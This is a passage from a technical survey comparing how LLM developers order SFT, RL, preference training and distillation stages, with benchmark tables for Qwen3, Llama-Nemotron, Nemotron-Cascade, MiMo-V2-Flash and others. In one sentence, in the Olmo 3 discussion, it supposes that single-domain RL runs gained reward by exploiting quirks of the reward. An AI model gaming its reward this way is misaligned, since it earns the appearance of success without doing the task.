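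The third stage, thinking mode fusion, used more SFT to add a non-thinking mode, with a flag in the prompt to switch between the two modes. SFT can undo earlier reinforcement learning, so to get the thinking examples, the team had the model it was about to train answer the first-stage problems, then filtered the answers. The non-thinking examples covered coding, maths, creative writing, role-play, translation and other tasks.

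The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, formatting, tool use and open-ended chat. Programs scored some responses, a judge model compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest. This stage was broader than preference training, so its results do not isolate the effect of the preference rewards.

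The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
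| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Over the two late stages, the model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, but gained 12 on IFEval, 7 on Arena-Hard and 22 on ToolUse, one of Alibaba's internal tests. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a general assistant, but if the model only had to solve contest problems, the team would have done better to stop after the second stage.

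Neither loss is large enough by itself to rule out chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 2.4-point drop is less than one problem. But both scores fell in both stages, which makes chance less likely. Most of the AIME loss occurred during SFT, as expected if SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but slightly more than half of the LiveCodeBench loss occurred during reinforcement learning.

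In non-thinking mode, general reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and left LiveCodeBench roughly unchanged. Performance fell in thinking mode, where the model already had heavy specialised training, so the stage did not harm maths in general.

The smaller Qwen3 models skipped most of the four-stage pipeline. They first imitated responses from the large models, then learned by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own responses and trains to match the large model's probabilities for each token. Alibaba compared this method with reinforcement learning on maths and coding, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. Distillation also raised pass@64 from 90.0 to 93.3, while reinforcement learning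 left it unchanged. These hours exclude training the teacher, so somebody still has to run the full pipeline once, but a developer who already has a good teacher has little reason to repeat all four stages at every size.

### Llama-Nemotron

NVIDIA split the late training into two parts, one for instructions that a program can check and one for general preferences. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) covers three models: Nano with 8 billion parameters, Super with 49 billion and Ultra with 253 billion. The team made Super and Ultra by shrinking Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, then training them further to recover the lost performance. Meta had already trained those Instruct models with rounds of SFT and DPO, so some preference training came before the reasoning training.

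All three models then went through SFT on data from a set of about 33 million examples, two thirds of them in maths. Many of the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek-R1. After that, the stages differed by size:

| Stage | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning RL | None | None | GRPO |
| Instruction-following RL | None | RLOO, under 120 steps | RLOO, under 120 steps |
| Preference stage | Offline RPO, two rounds of up to 400 steps | Online RPO, two rounds of 500 steps | GRPO, 30 steps |

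RLOO is similar to GRPO and compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) is similar to DPO but also uses how much higher the reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one. Nano's second round of RPO was aimed mainly at instruction following.

The team ran reasoning RL only on Ultra because, in early experiments, smaller models gained more from imitating a strong teacher. They removed problems that Super already solved at least 75% of the time and moved from easier problems to harder ones. This stage took about 140,000 GPU hours.

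NVIDIA published scores for each model after SFT and at the end, but no full set from in between. With reasoning switched on, they were:

| Benchmark | Nano, SFT | Nano, final | Super, SFT | Super, final | Ultra, SFT | Ultra, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.5 | 54.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (first half only for Nano) | 51.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 |
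| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 |
| IFEval | 69.9 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |

Super had no reasoning RL, yet its maths and science scores rose during the instruction-following and preference stages. Bercovich and colleagues report that the two rounds of RPO raised Arena-Hard from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved every other benchmark they used except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model focused on maths or coding, and the team guesses that the training helped the model use what it already knew. Alternatively, Super may have been undertrained after SFT, because the team trained it for a single pass through the data, though smaller experiments had suggested that three or four would be better. An undertrained model may improve with almost any sensible training, and the same preference stage might have lowered a better-trained model's scores.

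In Llama-Nemotron, reasoning SFT weakened instruction following, so the team added the RLOO stage. RPO then raised the chat score but lowered the IFEval score again, by an amount that is not public. Tuning for either chat or instruction following tended to hurt the other. For Super, the team merged checkpoints to get a reasonable balance, but it gave up on merging for the other models after mixed results. Developers who put preference training last therefore still have to choose which preferences to finish with, and those who care most about exact instruction following may want to finish with that.

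With reasoning switched off, Ultra's AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7 after SFT to 20.0 at the end of training, a loss that the averages would hide. The SFT model may have often reasoned at length even when told not to, until the rewards for correct formatting stopped it. If so, the lower score is partly a sign that the switch works.

### Llama 4 and the claim that early DPO limits exploration

For Llama 4, Meta replaced Llama 3's rounds of SFT and DPO with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), explains that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", which restricts exploration during reinforcement learning and worsens results, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths.

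Meta therefore used Llama models to judge how difficult its SFT examples were, and removed more than half of them because they were too easy. For Behemoth, a much larger model still in training at the time, it removed 95%. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between training the model and using the updated model to select prompts of medium or high difficulty. It used DPO last, to address what it calls corner cases in response quality.

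Meta published no results with a stage removed or moved, and no scores from between the stages. It also left out the number of DPO pairs and steps, so it is hard to tell how small the light stages were. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information about the models, relies on the same announcement for its account of post-training. Ai2's measurement on Olmo 3, where DPO raised pass@k on AIME, counts against Meta's claim.

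Other teams support only the part of the claim about SFT. Alibaba deliberately kept its first SFT stage small. NVIDIA started reinforcement learning for Ultra from an earlier SFT checkpoint, rather than a higher-scoring one, because the final results were better. DeepSeek argued that human-written solutions can limit exploration because they often omit reflection and checking. None of the three published figures from a controlled comparison, though Aphale and Liu's experiments with overlong SFT also support this part of the claim.

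However, heavy SFT doesn't always prevent gains from later reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Dev3 on 800,000 examples for two or three passes, and reinforcement learning still raised its Codeforces rating by 283 points. The reasoning examples in that set came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and they included the reflection that DeepSeek found missing from human solutions. The content of the SFT data may matter more than the amount, but Meta changed both at once, since removing easy examples also made the dataset smaller.

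The only evidence for the claim about DPO is Meta's own statement. The claim may well be true of Meta's DPO data, since pairs that mostly reward a familiar chat style could narrow a model's reasoning. Olmo 3's pairs, however, contrasted the reasoning of a strong model with that of a weak one.

### The price of a late preference stage

Where teams measured the effect, the later training stages lowered reasoning scores by a few points at most. Qwen3 lost between 2 and 3 points in maths and coding over two stages, DeepSeek-R1 lost almost nothing on balance, and Llama-Nemotron Super improved. The loss was much larger for Lanchantin and colleagues, whose chat stage erased all the gains from their maths stage and left maths performance lower than before that stage.

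DeepSeek and Alibaba kept training on reasoning during the late stages, while Lanchantin's team trained on chat alone. The running example shows why continued reasoning training should help. Suppose a model that has finished its main reasoning training answers 17 × 24 in one of three ways: a plain correct answer, a friendly correct answer, or a friendly wrong answer of 398. Suppose also that later training on chat prompts carries over to maths and multiplies the weight of friendly answers by 4, and that maths prompts in the same stage multiply the weight of correct answers by 4.

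| | Plain, correct | Friendly, correct | Friendly, wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After chat training alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After chat and maths training together | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Chat training alone lowers accuracy, even with no preference for wrong answers, because the friendly answers were wrong more often. Adding maths prompts fixes this, but the share of friendly answers then reaches only 0.38 instead of 0.50.

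Developers can replay earlier training in two ways. DeepSeek kept reasoning prompts and their programmatic rewards in the final stage. Alibaba put the model's own reasoning samples into the SFT stage that followed reinforcement learning. The second method needs no checker during training, and it is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers causes little forgetting. But Alibaba drew its samples before the stage began, so they weren't fully on-policy.

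The other common precaution is to keep preference training short. NVIDIA trained Ultra on preferences for 30 steps, and DeepSeek stopped after 400 because Codeforces performance was falling. This precaution has the best evidence of any in these recipes, because the damage grew with the length of training on the preference reward.

NVIDIA also used very low learning rates in the preference stage, which made each update smaller. The rates were $7 \times 10^{-7}$ for Nano, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Super and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for Ultra, about 140, 12 and 33 times lower than the highest rate reported for each model's SFT. The KL penalty, by contrast, can't have constrained Super much, because its strength was only 0.00001, which is 3,000 times weaker than Nano's.

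These precautions also make it hard to say how much an ordinary late DPO stage would hurt reasoning. DeepSeek and Alibaba finished with reinforcement learning, Super used online RPO, and Meta, which did finish with DPO, released no measurements. The closest measured case is Nano, which had two rounds of offline RPO on its own samples. It gained 9.4 points on IFEval but lost 1.2 on AIME 2024 and 4.5 on half of AIME 2025. That half has only 15 problems, so the 4.5-point loss is about two thirds of a problem.

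## Many RL stages in a row, one mixed run, or merged specialists

DeepSeek-R1 and its contemporaries went through two or three reinforcement learning stages. By the end of 2025, developers wanted to train on many more kinds of task, such as contest programming, software repair, tool use, working with long documents and following exact instructions. Each kind has its own prompts and way of computing a reward. A developer can train on one kind after another, mix them all in a single run, or train a separate specialist model on each and then combine the specialists. All three approaches have produced strong models. The direct comparisons used small models, and a single mixed run did about as well as combined specialists.

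### One domain after another

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in six stages: SFT, RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instruction following, maths, contest programming and software repair in turn. Every stage after SFT used GRPO without a KL penalty and drew new samples for each update.

The team trained on maths and code in separate stages mainly because code takes much longer to check. A program can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running the tests for one batch of code took nearly seven minutes, even after the team had sped it up. In a mixed run, the maths samples would have to wait until the code tests finished. Separate stages also let the team choose a response length and a sampling temperature for each domain.

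These are the scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before it answers:

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
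| LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

RLHF raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, although its prompts included no maths or contest programming, while the later programming stage added only 2.9. The team attributes the gain from RLHF to shorter, less repetitive reasoning. The reward model normally received only the final answer, and responses that reached the 12,000-token limit without one tended to score badly, so the model learned to reach an answer within the limit.

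RLHF also lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, partly because the reward model's preferences can conflict with the exact constraints that IFEval checks. The next stage more than reversed this drop but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points. An early version of that stage had lowered it further, because it rewarded any response that met the constraints, however badly written. For this model, the team added a bonus for quality. A response that met every constraint earned 1 plus up to 1 more from the reward model, and any other response earned 0.

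The later stages did little harm. Arena-Hard fell another 2.3 points during maths training and ended 4.1 points below its peak, while AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench ended at or near their peaks.

NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues give four reasons why earlier skills survived. The model learns from its own samples, and reinforcement learning rewards outcomes instead of exact wording. The rewards for different domains mostly agree, since accurate and concise answers help in all of them. The team also kept the domains' prompts apart and trained general skills before specialised ones. In an early experiment that left maths prompts in the RLHF data, AIME 2025 performance dropped by 2%.

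The first reason agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but the team overstates it. The team argues that the model keeps sampling old behaviour for as long as that behaviour is useful, but a maths stage never samples replies to chat prompts, so nothing in that stage would correct a decline in chat. The third reason fits the scores better, because the one clear conflict in the table is between two rewards with competing aims, one for responses that people like and one for meeting exact constraints.

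The team first ran maths and programming before RLHF, but found that maths training worked better from the RLHF model, which started with stronger reasoning and needed fewer steps. Skipping the instruction stage before maths hardly changed the maths results. For a version of the model that can also answer without reasoning, swapping RLHF and instruction following produced "much worse results", but the team gives no figures.

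### The same pair of stages, reversed

Three months later, NVIDIA reversed the order of that pair. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on instruction following first, then ran a short mixed stage on science questions, tool use and structured output. Distillation came next, followed by RLHF, long documents, contest programming and software repair.

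They made the swap because instruction training could still hurt chat, while the new RLHF stage barely affected instruction following. The new stage used a larger reward model that generated reasoning before scoring, added a KL penalty, and ran for about 30 steps instead of 800. Any of these changes could explain its smaller effect on instruction following.

In both versions, the stage that did more harm to the other went first, leaving the milder stage to repair the damage. Putting the more harmful stage first is a more useful rule than either fixed order, and it fits Yang and colleagues' view that the best order is "not a universal constant".

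Even with a good order, some skills declined. After the first two reinforcement learning stages, the team's best teacher for maths was still the SFT checkpoint, probably because training on checkable tasks had shortened the model's reasoning. The team repaired this with on-policy distillation, which Alibaba had used to train small Qwen3 models from large ones. The teachers were earlier checkpoints of the same model: the SFT model for maths, a copy trained with RLHF for chat, and the model from the preceding stages for everything else. The distillation usually converged in 40 to 50 steps.

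In a maths-only test, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. On the hard-prompt part of Arena-Hard, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. These comparisons don't count the training of the teachers, and the chat teacher was itself trained with RLHF. They show that distillation quickly restores a skill that another checkpoint already has.

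Zhipu AI made a similar repair at the end of its training sequence. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model trained with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, on agent tasks such as coding and search, and on general qualities such as factual accuracy, tone and writing. According to the team, optimising for one objective after another can make a model progressively lose earlier skills. It therefore added a final stage that distilled the last checkpoints of earlier stages into the model, using prompts from those stages' training sets. Because a teacher scores every token, the method doesn't need to compare a group of responses, so the team sampled one per prompt instead of the 32 it had used for reasoning.

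The reasoning stage of GLM-5 was a mixed run of maths, science, coding and reasoning with tools in roughly equal shares, and the team saw steady gains in all four. Yang and colleagues also mixed domains when they found no interference between them and the responses took similar time to check. But when they added other domains to the long-document stage, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell.

### Everything in one run

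Mixing all the tasks in one run is a way to avoid forgetting, since every skill stays in training until the end. DeepSeek gave this reason for combining reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single GRPO stage when it trained DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Before this final stage, according to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning and ran SFT on their outputs, so the mixed run started from a model that had already learned from specialists.

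The Olmo 3 team tested mixing more directly. Training on several domains together gave lower rewards during training than training on one domain, but test scores were no worse. The single-domain runs may have gained some of their extra reward by exploiting quirks of the reward, which is harder to do when the prompts are more varied, so the lower reward in mixed runs is not clear evidence that the domains were competing.

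The Chinese company Moonshot also chose a joint run for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. After SFT on text alone, it trained the model on text and images together, across coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks. Lambert and Timbers think that mixing maths, code and agent tasks eventually trades some abilities off against others. They see this as one reason many developers have turned to specialists. Another is that separate teams can train them in parallel.

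### How multi-teacher distillation works

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines the specialists without averaging their weights or imitating a fixed set of their answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run SFT to produce a general checkpoint.
2. Train copies of it separately, usually with reinforcement learning on one domain each. These are the teachers.
3. Have the student, usually the general checkpoint, write its own response to a prompt. Choose the teacher by the prompt's domain.
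4. Have that teacher compute the probability of each token the student wrote, and train the student to match. Repeat with new responses.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the teacher for prompt $x$. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, whereas forward KL averages over the teacher's. As *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) points out, developers can implement this by replacing one line of their GRPO code, so that each token's advantage becomes the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

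Suppose a student multiplying 17 × 24 has correctly written 17 × 20 = 340 and has just reached "17 × 4 =". The maths teacher and the student give the next token these probabilities:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 68 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

If the student writes 58, that token gets a large negative advantage. The earlier tokens get an advantage near zero because the teacher would also have written them. So does the final sum, 340 + 58 = 398, because the teacher would write the same result after the 58. GRPO would give every token in the failed response the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

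Weighting the three advantages by the student's probabilities and changing the sign gives a reverse KL of 1.23 at this position. A developer can estimate it from the one token the student sampled, which is noisy, or compute it exactly over the whole vocabulary, which takes far more memory and communication.

Each prompt has just one teacher, so the student never gets conflicting targets from the maths and chat teachers for the same response. Learning from one teacher can still interfere with learning from the other, because both change the same student weights. The loss is lowest when the student matches its teacher, so the method doesn't train the student to surpass it.

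### From MiMo-V2-Flash to the releases of late 2026

Xiaomi introduced the approach in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), for a model with 309 billion parameters. The teachers covered search, coding, tool use, maths, general reasoning and safety. To lift the ceiling, the team added a second term to the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}$$

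The outcome advantage comes from an ordinary reward, as in GRPO, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With this term, the student can still benefit from finding a better solution than its teacher's.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use in conversation) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
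| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.9 | 84.9 (the student itself) | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks in the full table, usually by less than a point. The team's claim that the method preserves peak performance "across all domains" is too strong, given the losses in creative writing and web research.

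On BrowseComp, the student closed only about a third of the gap. The best teacher there was an SFT model, while the other teachers with a clear lead came from reinforcement learning. SFT tends to move a model further from its starting point, which may have made this teacher harder to learn from. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) offers a way to check for this by measuring how much the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens overlap on text the student has written. When the overlap is low, the teacher's signal is harder for the student to use.

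Xiaomi also compared this distillation method with plain reinforcement learning on maths and code, and judged distillation more effective. But the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing only the final stages leaves out much of the training that distillation required.

DeepSeek adopted the method in April 2026, four months after V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for domains such as maths, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. A single student then learns from all of them by reverse KL. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and computed the loss over the full vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The switch shows DeepSeek's preference, but V4 also had a new architecture and new pretraining, so comparing the finished models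 can't measure the switch's effect.

According to Lambert and Timbers, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, also had more than ten teachers. After the first round of distillation, the team refreshed the teachers and distilled from them again. Xiaomi had proposed such a cycle, in which the combined student goes through specialised training again to produce better teachers.

The student itself can also be one of the teachers, as it was for MiMo-V2-Flash. In Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, a frozen copy of the student is the teacher for prompts on which the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*. The loss is then the KL penalty from RLHF, applied only to prompts where the developer wants the model's behavior to stay the same.

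Four releases since June follow the same plan: *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Specialists | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | July | 12 | KL over the full vocabulary, no other reward |
| Motif 3 | August | 7 | Sampled tokens only, no outcome reward |
| Beam | November | 2 | Reverse KL over the full vocabulary |
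| Micius-Flash | November | 4 | Forward KL on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with the rest grouped |

Beam avoids having to choose whether reasoning or preference training comes first. One expert was trained on reasoning and agent tasks, the other on helpfulness, safety and conversation, and the student learned from both in the same stage. Micius-Flash is unusual in using forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to any continuation that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on a few of those continuations, which the Solar team regards as an advantage.

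Not every developer has switched. Besides Kimi K2.5, Lambert and Timbers point to Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them by SFT on their written solutions, and finished with more reinforcement learning. This pipeline is closer to DeepSeek-V3.2's than to V4's.

### Specialists against a mixed run

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, testing four small Qwen models in two settings. In all eight cases, one mixed reinforcement learning run recovered most of the specialists' gains. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, it came close to or beat the specialists.

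Weight merging, which combines the specialists' parameters without further training, recovered 99.0% of the specialists' gains on Qwen3-8B and 87.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over both settings. It worked better when the specialists' domains overlapped less. Computing a merge takes minutes on a CPU, but choosing a good one still requires tests on GPUs.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares distillation with mixed training on four kinds of reasoning puzzle. Distillation quickly approached the specialists' average of about 44.7 and then stalled. Mixed reinforcement learning improved more slowly but reached 47.7 after 300 updates. A third method trains the student on the checker's reward and amplifies only the part of each update that points in the direction the teacher moved during its own training. It reached 58.8. The experiment was designed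 for students that can surpass their teachers, so the ceiling of pure distillation matters more here than it usually would. The result still supports Xiaomi's decision to keep an outcome reward.

Distillation may not even need to be on-policy. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that well-tuned distillation on fixed data performs as well as on-policy distillation for text specialists that share a base model. If this holds for large models, Microsoft loses little by using SFT to combine specialists.

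These experiments cover only a handful of domains, so they can't rule out that mixed training fails with ten or more, as Lambert and Timbers expect. But they make it doubtful that quality alone justifies using specialists. The stronger argument for specialists is that they are easier to update. With a mixed run, a change to the coding data may mean retuning everything, while a team with a separate coding specialist can retrain that one model and distil again.

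Running RL stages strictly one after another has the least support among developers. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, describes industry recipes as a combination of forking, merging and some sequential training, and calls Nemotron-Cascade "not accepted as state-of-the-art". NVIDIA's second version of Nemotron-Cascade moved towards the mainstream by adding a mixed stage and distillation.

### Distillation before reinforcement learning

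Distillation can also come earlier, as preparation for RLVR. Most recipes use SFT at that stage, but Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found that on-policy distillation works better, at least for a small model. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student and the finished 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher. They trained the student either by SFT on the teacher's correct solutions or by distillation on the student's own responses, then ran the same GRPO procedure from several checkpoints of each kind. They averaged the scores over six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

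Both groups started GRPO at similar accuracy, with the SFT models slightly ahead. After 260 steps, the distilled models scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT models between 33.4% and 36.8%. The SFT models had stalled by step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving. Entropy doesn't explain the gap, because some SFT models started with higher entropy and still finished with lower accuracy. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares the student by training it on the kind of text it will explore during GRPO.

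The highest score after GRPO, 43.1%, came from the distillation checkpoint at step 50, which was also the most accurate before GRPO. Later checkpoints matched the teacher more closely but did worse on the benchmarks, and GRPO brought them only to between 38.5% and 40.8%. A developer should therefore stop distilling when accuracy peaks, even if the loss is still falling. The exact step is less certain, because each checkpoint had only one GRPO run.

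When the order was reversed, the student's score fell from 38.5% after RLVR to 28.4% after distillation, even though its teacher scored about 42%. That seems to contradict GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, which both used distillation after reinforcement learning to repair a model. The choice of teacher probably explains the difference. NVIDIA and Zhipu used checkpoints from the student's own history, while Acikgoz and colleagues used a larger model with a different training history and a different way of writing solutions.

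A larger teacher didn't help either. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion one lowered the student's accuracy from 32.7% to 29.3%. Training the 14-billion one with RLVR first was far more effective:

| Preparation before 200 steps of distillation | Student's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Short SFT for the student | 35.3% |
| RLVR for the teacher | 42.2% |
| Both | 43.8% |

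The last student had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored about as high as the best student trained with distillation and then GRPO. This is nearly a test of whether a small model needs its own reinforcement learning, but the RLVR for this student's teacher took extra computation.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, frame the same idea in terms of scarce data, asking which model should train on a limited set of problems with checkable answers. Their workflow starts with GRPO on a large teacher. The student then warms up on the teacher's responses with forward KL, and continues on its own responses with on-policy distillation. GRPO on the student is an optional last stage. The results below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

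| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student alone | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Teacher GRPO, warm-up, distillation | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, without teacher GRPO | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| The same, without the warm-up | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, without on-policy distillation | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Training the teacher with GRPO matters most. Without it, the student learned less from a much larger model than from its own attempts, and the same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The workflow held the number of labelled problems constant but not the computation. GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model takes several times as much computation per token as on the first, smaller student, so a developer with many labelled problems and few GPUs might choose a different workflow.

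To test the optional last stage, Sang and colleagues split the problems in half. Teacher training and distillation on the first half brought the student to 75.4 on MATH-500, and GRPO on the second half raised it to 78.5. Extra training on the first half gave only 75.7, so nearly all of the gain came from new problems rather than more updates. But using all the problems for the teacher, with no student GRPO, had reached 79.3. The 0.8-point difference is about one standard error, so the results don't clearly favor using the second half for the teacher over using it for the student.

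## Process supervision as a stage or as a reward inside a stage

Process supervision gives a model feedback on every step of a solution. It needs only something that can judge steps, whereas on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on every token, needs a teacher that already has the skill. Process supervision can enter a training chain at three points. Developers can train a process reward model (PRM) beforehand, in a separate run that leaves the language model unchanged, and use it to choose among sampled solutions. They can build preference pairs in which the two solutions diverge at the first wrong step, then train on them with DPO. They can also reward each step during PPO or GRPO.

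In early comparisons, step rewards beat outcome rewards by up to about two points. But those comparisons used a learned model to score outcomes as well as steps, whereas most reasoning models are now trained with programs that check the final answer.

### From human step labels to automatic ones

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using GSM8K. Final-answer feedback alone led to about as many correct answers and took less labelling. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed step feedback or a reward model that imitated that feedback. Among solutions with a correct final answer, their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

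Step feedback also improved accuracy on the harder MATH problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a PRM on them. When the PRM chose one of 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. The team used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, so the result provides little evidence about using step scores as a training reward.

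Human labels are expensive, particularly for difficult maths. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an automatic test that counts a step as good if the correct answer can still be reached from it. A second model, the completer, writes eight continuations from each step of a sampled solution. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

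In the running example, a solution to 17 × 24 first computes 17 × 20 = 340. If the next step is 17 × 4 = 68, all eight continuations might reach 408, making the soft and hard labels both 1. If the next step is 17 × 4 = 58, perhaps one of the eight corrects the error. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is still 1. A completer that corrects the error 10% of the time would give this step a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases. The team used hard labels anyway because they fit a standard language-model training setup, and labelled about 440,000 solutions.

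*Math-Shepherd* then ran PPO on two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through SFT on maths. One version of each model received a reward from an outcome reward model at the end of each solution, and the other received a reward from the PRM at the end of each step.

| Training after SFT | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
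| Rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, outcome rewards | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, step rewards | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The smallest gain is about one standard error, but the consistency is encouraging. The weak point is the baseline, a learned outcome reward model that sometimes misjudges answers. The team did not try PPO with a program that checks answers instead. The step labels came from checking final answers, so they mainly add the location of the error.

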